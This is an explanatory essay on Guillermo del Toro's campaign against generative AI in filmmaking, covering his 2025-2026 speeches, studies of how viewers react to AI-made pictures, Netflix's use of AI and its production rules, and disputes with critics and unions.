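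There is little evidence on beginners' jobs in film. For *Future Unscripted*, CVL Economics (2024) surveyed 300 entertainment industry leaders in late 2023, and three quarters said generative AI had helped to eliminate, reduce or consolidate jobs in their division. The Animation Guild, the union for animation workers, helped commission the survey. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used better data, from American payroll records. They found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, while employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady. This is the pattern del Toro fears, but their clearest examples were software developers and customer service staff, and economists still disagree about how much of the decline AI caused.

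Animators' skills can also remain useful after their tools are replaced. When Steven Spielberg chose computer animation over stop-motion for the dinosaurs in "Jurassic Park" (1993), the stop-motion animator Phil Tippett thought his craft was obsolete. Spielberg kept him on to supervise how the dinosaurs moved, and some of Tippett's animators posed them with a jointed model wired to a computer. Their knowledge still applied because somebody had to decide every movement. Generative AI leaves far fewer of those decisions to the user, so an older animator has less to teach. This is the best reason to think that del Toro's worry isn't just the old one about CGI.

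### How people respond to AI-made pictures

Del Toro also said in DiLillo (2025), *Guillermo del Toro Finds Beauty in the Beast in Frankenstein*, "I believe that people can tell when a set is real," and he said the same of handmade props. Researchers have not tested this for film sets, but they have for still pictures, and the results are not encouraging for his view.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed a 2024 test by the blog Astral Codex Ten. The test showed readers 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-made, and asked which ones a human had made. The median score among the 11,123 respondents was 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The two pictures most often named as favourites were both AI-made. Even among those with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-made favourite, and four fifths of that group believed a person had made it.

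People were also 22 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite, after Chen and colleagues adjusted for how human the picture looked to everyone else and how readily each person answered "human". Perhaps people take their own pleasure as a sign that a person made the picture, or perhaps they enjoy a picture more once they believe a person made it. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Readers of one blog also don't represent the public, and the organiser had removed AI images with obvious faults. Still, the test is evidence against any claim that people don't enjoy AI pictures. It doesn't show whether anyone would cry at one, the standard del Toro set in London in 2024.

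He gets more support from experiments in which people are told who made the work. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Where does the bias begin?*, showed 65 people 40 paintings and labelled half of them as human-made and half as AI-made. AI had made them all, and the researchers swapped the labels between groups so that each painting appeared equally often under both. People liked the same paintings less when they believed AI had made them. In a later experiment, this gap was much smaller when viewers had to keep a four-digit number in mind, which left them little attention for interpretation. It also shrank when each painting came with about 30 words of explanation.

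Wang and colleagues suggest that the AI label stops viewers from finding meaning in a picture because they no longer expect anyone to have intended any. If so, del Toro is right that people look to art for contact with another person. Yet a short text restored part of what was missing, even though no painter had intended anything.

*Struggle Premium* (Sultana, Islam and colleagues, 2026) also found that information about the time spent on a work and videos of its making did most to raise people's opinion of it, and 72.9% of participants said they would pay more for human-made work. The publicity for "Pan's Labyrinth" offered this kind of information when it cited the work of 1,300 people. But signs of effort also improved people's opinion of AI-made work. Imperfections had little effect, which slightly weakens del Toro's idea that people love things because they look handmade.

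### The CGI in "Frankenstein"

Ruimy complained that "Frankenstein" and del Toro's other recent films are so polished and so full of CGI that AI could have made them, or at least helped. Del Toro told DiLillo that digital effects "should only exist where set construction, prop building, wardrobe creation cannot go". On Reddit he described this as a personal quest, saying that Nolan fights for shooting on film while he himself fights for puppets, make-up and real props. He added that he finds it beautiful that each director wants something different.

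"Frankenstein" mostly follows the rule. When del Toro presented it at the Lumière festival in Lyon in October 2025, he said that all the sets were real and built to human scale, and that the crew had also made painstaking miniatures, Euronews reported. The crew built the Arctic ship at full size in Toronto, on a rig that could rock it. Jacob Elordi played the Creature in prosthetics designed by Mike Hill. The wolves that attack the old man's cottage are CGI, which the rule would allow because no workshop can build a pack of running wolves.

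The rule defends del Toro against the charge of hypocrisy about CGI, but it does not exclude generative AI. A generator might make the wolves as well as an animator could, and set builders would lose nothing. To exclude generative AI, del Toro also needs his 2023 Toronto argument that an animator's personality passes into a computer model, and his argument about apprenticeship.

The glossy look may not come mainly from CGI. Del Toro has shot on digital cameras since "Pacific Rim" (2013), and he told Fordham that he and the cinematographer Dan Laustsen use them to pursue "a painterly effect". But this doesn't support his belief that people can tell when a set is real, because Ruimy, who writes about films every day, watched a film full of real sets and was reminded of AI.

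## The dispute in Hollywood over his speeches

Del Toro first explained the Pale Man argument in September 2026. For most of the year before that, people in the film industry heard his views on AI in short speeches at screenings and award ceremonies, where he swore more and explained less of his reasoning.

### From Lyon to Palm Springs

The speeches began in Lyon on 15 October 2025, when del Toro presented "Frankenstein" at the Lumière festival. Mouriquand (2025), in *Lumière Film Festival*, reported his complaint that "we're told that art is not important" and that we can make it on an app. He called his film an opera "made by humans for humans" and finished by telling AI to go fuck itself. He repeated most of this over the next eight months.

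Three days later, a clip of him shouting "Fuck AI" at a screening was spreading online. Netflix Junkie's *F--- AI* (2025) reports loud cheers but does not name the city. Donaldson (2025), in *Guillermo Del Toro Compares His Victor Frankenstein to Tech Bros*, reproduces a post of the clip dated 18 October and credited to Vanity Fair. He therefore can't have shouted it at the Directors Guild of America's screening in Los Angeles, which DGA's *Director Guillermo del Toro discusses Frankenstein* dates to 25 October. Neither account of the clip describes the crowd chanting the words with him.

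Del Toro said "fuck AI" again at the Gotham Awards in New York on 1 December, at the end of a thank-you to his crew. He named the designers, builders, make-up artists, composers and editors, and said their artistry shone on every frame of a film "willfully made by humans, for humans". The audience laughed and applauded, according to TheWrap's *Guillermo del Toro Declares ‘F–k AI’ During Gotham Awards Acceptance Speech* (2025). In this setting, the remark sounded like a defence of the crew's work, and perhaps of their jobs, although he said at Comic-Con the next July that jobs were not the point.

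At Palm Springs on 4 January 2026, del Toro urged younger directors to believe in their art at a time when "they tell you art is not important", and said that telling people this is "always the prelude to fascism". PinkNews' *Guillermo del Toro says AI art is a 'prelude to fascism'* applied the phrase to AI art instead. In the longer transcript in The Playlist's *Guillermo del Toro Says "When They Tell You Art Is Not Important"*, he condemns what people say about art, and then gives the claim that an app can make it as another example. Variety, which hosted the event, had already merged the two remarks in a post that Dark Horizons (2026) reproduces. The mistake is understandable, because in Lyon he had mentioned the app and then, almost immediately, "the aesthetics of fascism".

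Del Toro's "always" is historically wrong. Mussolini opened the Cinecittà film studios in 1937. That same year, the Nazis put on an exhibition of "degenerate" art to teach the public to despise it. Both regimes thought art important enough to fund or ban. Del Toro knows this, since in his "Pinocchio" Mussolini attends a puppet show and has the puppet shot for mocking him. He was closer to the history when he went on to ask why "they" want art so badly if it matters so little.

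Del Toro did not say who "they" were. At the Sundance festival that winter, he made the same complaint without mentioning AI, and he seemed to mean the very rich. *Guillermo del Toro Returns to the Sundance Film Festival* (Spicer, 2026) quotes him saying that people are told art is unimportant because someone is afraid of it, and that those who make life impossible are "up there", not beside us.

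### The dinner on 15 June 2026

Del Toro repeated the line about the app at Cannes in May, after a screening of the restored "Pan's Labyrinth". TheWrap's *Cannes* (2026) reports that he linked it with the idea that resistance is useless, and that he took hope from Ofelia and the thought of at least leaving a mark.

A month later he spoke at a dinner in Hollywood, to people with more power over how studios use AI. The dinner was a fundraiser in his honour, and Cate Blanchett had already presented him with the Fellowship of the British Film Institute (BFI) in London on 6 May, according to The Future of the Force (2026). Geo.tv (2026) mistakenly reports that he received it at the dinner. The event raised money for the BFI's National Archive and for a festival that projects every film from a print. Del Toro had promised the BFI a third of his archive.

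Ted Sarandos, the co-chief executive of Netflix, introduced del Toro. Sarandos recalled that he went into their first meeting, about the animated series "Trollhunters", wondering why a master film-maker was bothering with a cartoon, and then watched him "create a universe in front of my eyes". Two other senior Netflix executives attended the event, as did the directors Michael Mann and Jon Favreau, and Doug Jones, the actor who played the Pale Man.

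Del Toro said that "we are on the verge of image illiteracy", and then said the same of cinema. He traced image-making back to cave walls and called the pact between man and image sacred. He said an image exists "to connect us, to make us feel beauty", not just to be there.

IANS, an Indian news agency relaying Variety's report, wrote that he also called artificial intelligence a form of "natural stupidity". Geo.tv and Ruimy used almost the same sentence, so the reports probably all go back to one journalist. For three years he had said he feared natural stupidity rather than AI, so this would be a real change of mind, shifting the blame from people to software. But the reports put only the words "natural stupidity" in quotation marks. He may have repeated his old joke and been quoted without its first half.

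He didn't define "image illiteracy" either. If literacy includes writing, image generators have arguably spread it, since people who cannot draw can now make pictures. The phrase makes more sense if he meant reading, and had in mind people who know few old films and treat an image as something to fill a screen. The occasion supports this interpretation. Geo.tv reports that as a teenager in Guadalajara he wrote to the BFI asking for 16mm prints to show at his cinema club. AI would then be only one cause, and IANS mentions business consolidation in the film industry and political polarisation alongside it. He gave no evidence that people understand images less well than they used to.

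### Netflix's use of generative AI

On 16 July, a month after Sarandos introduced del Toro, Netflix told shareholders in a letter that about 300 of its films and series had used generative AI so far that year. In the letter, quoted in Dark Horizons' *Netflix Used AI On 300 Programs In 2026* (2026), Netflix describes uses at every stage from first concepts to release. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the use was in post-production, where crews enhanced crowd scenes, opening shots of invented worlds and historical battles. Sarandos said that without AI, some productions would have had to scale back key shots because they lacked the money or the time.

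The figure counts titles and doesn't measure how much AI each one uses, so a drama that used AI to enlarge one crowd counts as much as "The American Experiment", a documentary series with about 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage. Fortune reports that Netflix made those minutes twice as fast and at half the cost. The A.V. Club's *You've already ingested AI-generated content, boasts Netflix exec* reports that a Netflix executive was still giving the number as 300 in October, so it was probably out of date by then.

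Willison (2025) quotes the five core conditions of Netflix's August 2025 rules. The output must not copy identifiable features of protected work. The tools must not keep the production's material or train on it, and should run in a secure environment where possible. Anything generated must be temporary and stay out of the finished programme. AI must not replace performances or union-covered work without consent.

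A production that cannot confirm it meets all five conditions has to ask Netflix, which may approve the use in writing. The 17 minutes in "The American Experiment" were clearly one of these difficult cases. ETCentric's *Netflix Publishes Partner Guidelines for GenAI Production Use* adds that producers should avoid made-up material that viewers could mistake for real events, which is a sensitive issue in a documentary.

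In public, Netflix talks about craft in terms del Toro might accept. Netflix's *Innovation for Filmmaking, By Filmmakers* announced that the company was buying InterPositive, which the actor and director Ben Affleck founded to build AI tools for film crews. Affleck says in the announcement that storytelling depends on human judgement, "the kind that takes decades to build". His team filmed its own training material on a soundstage, which partly addresses the complaint that AI learns from the work of artists who never agreed to it. He wants software to handle problems like missing shots, bad lighting and backgrounds that need replacing. Del Toro would presumably ask how beginners will gain decades of experience if software does this work.

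Sarandos made a similar case on 7 December for "The Further Misadventures of Cliff Booth", which David Fincher directed for Netflix. According to *Ted Sarandos Says AI Made David Fincher’s ‘Cliff Booth’ Possible* (Bryant, 2026), he said AI had made the film both possible and cheaper, and had removed only some menial technical labour while the creative work remained entirely human. He added that there was "a way bigger business in better movies" than in cheaper ones. This is a reasonable defence of one film, but the same question about beginners applies to the menial work.

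Del Toro's position at Netflix is comfortable but a little awkward. The company paid for "Frankenstein" and is developing his next stop-motion film, "The Buried Giant". Its chief content officer, Bela Bajaria, says in the InterPositive announcement that artists should decide how their films are made, so del Toro can refuse AI without breaking with his employer. Netflix can also honour him for refusing it while continuing to use it elsewhere. He does not mention any of this in the reports of the dinner.

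### Roger Avary and the argument from access

Roger Avary, who shared an Academy Award with Quentin Tarantino for writing "Pulp Fiction", dismissed the dinner speech as the "last ditch of a desperate critic". Ruimy, who quotes him, says Avary has turned to AI for his coming projects because he cannot finance films on del Toro's scale. The quoted words are only a jibe. Ruimy adds the argument that del Toro had more than $100 million for each of his recent films and thinks things should stay that way.

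Both parts of that claim are exaggerated. Del Toro put the cost of "Pinocchio" at $35 million when he was looking for a backer, and nobody reports him saying at the dinner that only people with large budgets should make films. Film Threat's *They Don’t Even Know Why They Hate AI* is ruder, and calls his remark "I'd rather die" a calculated act of "aesthetic aristocracy".

Still, the argument has some merit. In May 2026, during the Cannes festival but not as part of it, a start-up showcased its AI tools with "Hell Grind", a 95-minute fantasy about thieves and demons. Fifteen people made it for $500,000, less than 0.5% of the budget of "Frankenstein". That month "Copán La Leyenda", an AI-generated animated feature, opened in cinemas in Honduras, which makes few films. Critics and audiences hated it, but first features from small countries are often bad, and this one might not have existed without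 AI.

Del Toro has not answered Avary, but he could point out that directors were making cheap films before AI. Robert Rodriguez shot "El Mariachi" (1992) for about $7,000. AI has made spectacle cheap for everyone, including the studios. If Avary can put an army on screen for almost nothing, so can Netflix. An unknown director would still lack an audience like that of Netflix, whose members watched more than 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026, according to the company's *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026).

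His better answer is the apprenticeship argument, because junior crew jobs give people without money or connections a way into the industry. If AI removes those jobs, more people may make films alone, but fewer may learn to make them with others. Nobody yet knows which effect is larger. A director like Avary already has the training and lacks only the money, so he benefits from AI and loses little if junior jobs disappear. That makes him a poor guide to how beginners will fare.

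The charge of aristocracy is the weakest criticism of del Toro. He told the Sundance audience that he went five years without work after his first film and four more after his second. At the dinner he talked about teaching, and said that he and his colleagues should be "gate-holders" so that more people can come in and out of "the church of cinema". Critics can fairly reply that other people persisted as he did without succeeding, and that taking a class with him does not fund a film.

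Del Toro has also been more tolerant than his slogans suggest. In his 2024 talk in London, he said that AI should be "if at all, optional", which would leave Avary free to use it. "Fuck AI" hardly conveys that, and people who know only the slogan understandably take it as a verdict on their own work.

### Other film-makers and the rules

Few directors of del Toro's standing reject generative AI as completely as he does. Gizmodo's *Guillermo del Toro on Generative AI* describes George Miller, who made the "Mad Max" films, as embracing it as inevitable. In 2025, Miller led the jury of an Australian festival of AI films. Paul Schrader, who wrote "Taxi Driver", said in January 2025 that ChatGPT had given him good, original film ideas in seconds. Donaldson, who sides with del Toro, calls Schrader's enthusiasm "AI worship".

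James Cameron, del Toro's old friend and his adviser on the 3D conversion, falls somewhere in between. He joined the board of Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, in 2024, and has said he hopes AI will make effects cheaper. But in late 2025 he called generating an actor from a text prompt horrifying. Gizmodo quotes Jason Blum, whose company produces low-budget horror, as saying that the consumer "does not care" whether something is AI. The experiments with labelled paintings suggest that people often do care once they are told that something is AI.

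The Academy has not taken del Toro's side. Under its rules for the 2026 awards, using generative AI neither helped nor harmed a film's chances, so AI-made scenery could have competed against the sets of "Frankenstein". The Academy did ask voters to consider how central a human was to the creative work.

The unions won firmer protection through the 2023 strikes. No Film School's *Guillermo del Toro Would "Rather Die" Than Use AI* describes AI as a central issue in those strikes. The writers' contract barred studios from treating AI as an author or forcing writers to use it, and required studios to disclose any AI-made material they gave to writers. The actors' contract required consent and payment for digital copies of performers. Both contracts ran until mid-2026, and the unions were negotiating new ones during the months when del Toro gave his speeches.

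These protections are weakest in post-production, where Netflix uses AI most. Donaldson points out that most visual effects workers are not unionised. StreamTV Insider's *Netflix publishes partner guidelines for GenAI use in content production* notes that Netflix operates in 190 countries, many of them not covered by Hollywood's union agreements. Netflix first spoke openly about generative AI in connection with an Argentinian series, "The Eternaut", and two of the titles it named in July 2026 were Indian and Brazilian. Del Toro's slogan applies to these workers too, but it gives them no enforceable protection.

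Reports of his speeches quote him, often with delight, but none credits him with changing a decision by a studio, a union or the Academy. Gizmodo noted in October 2025 that more and more films carry a credit saying they used no generative AI, but the horror film "Heretic" had such a credit in 2024, before these speeches. His views have clearly shaped production decisions only on his own films.
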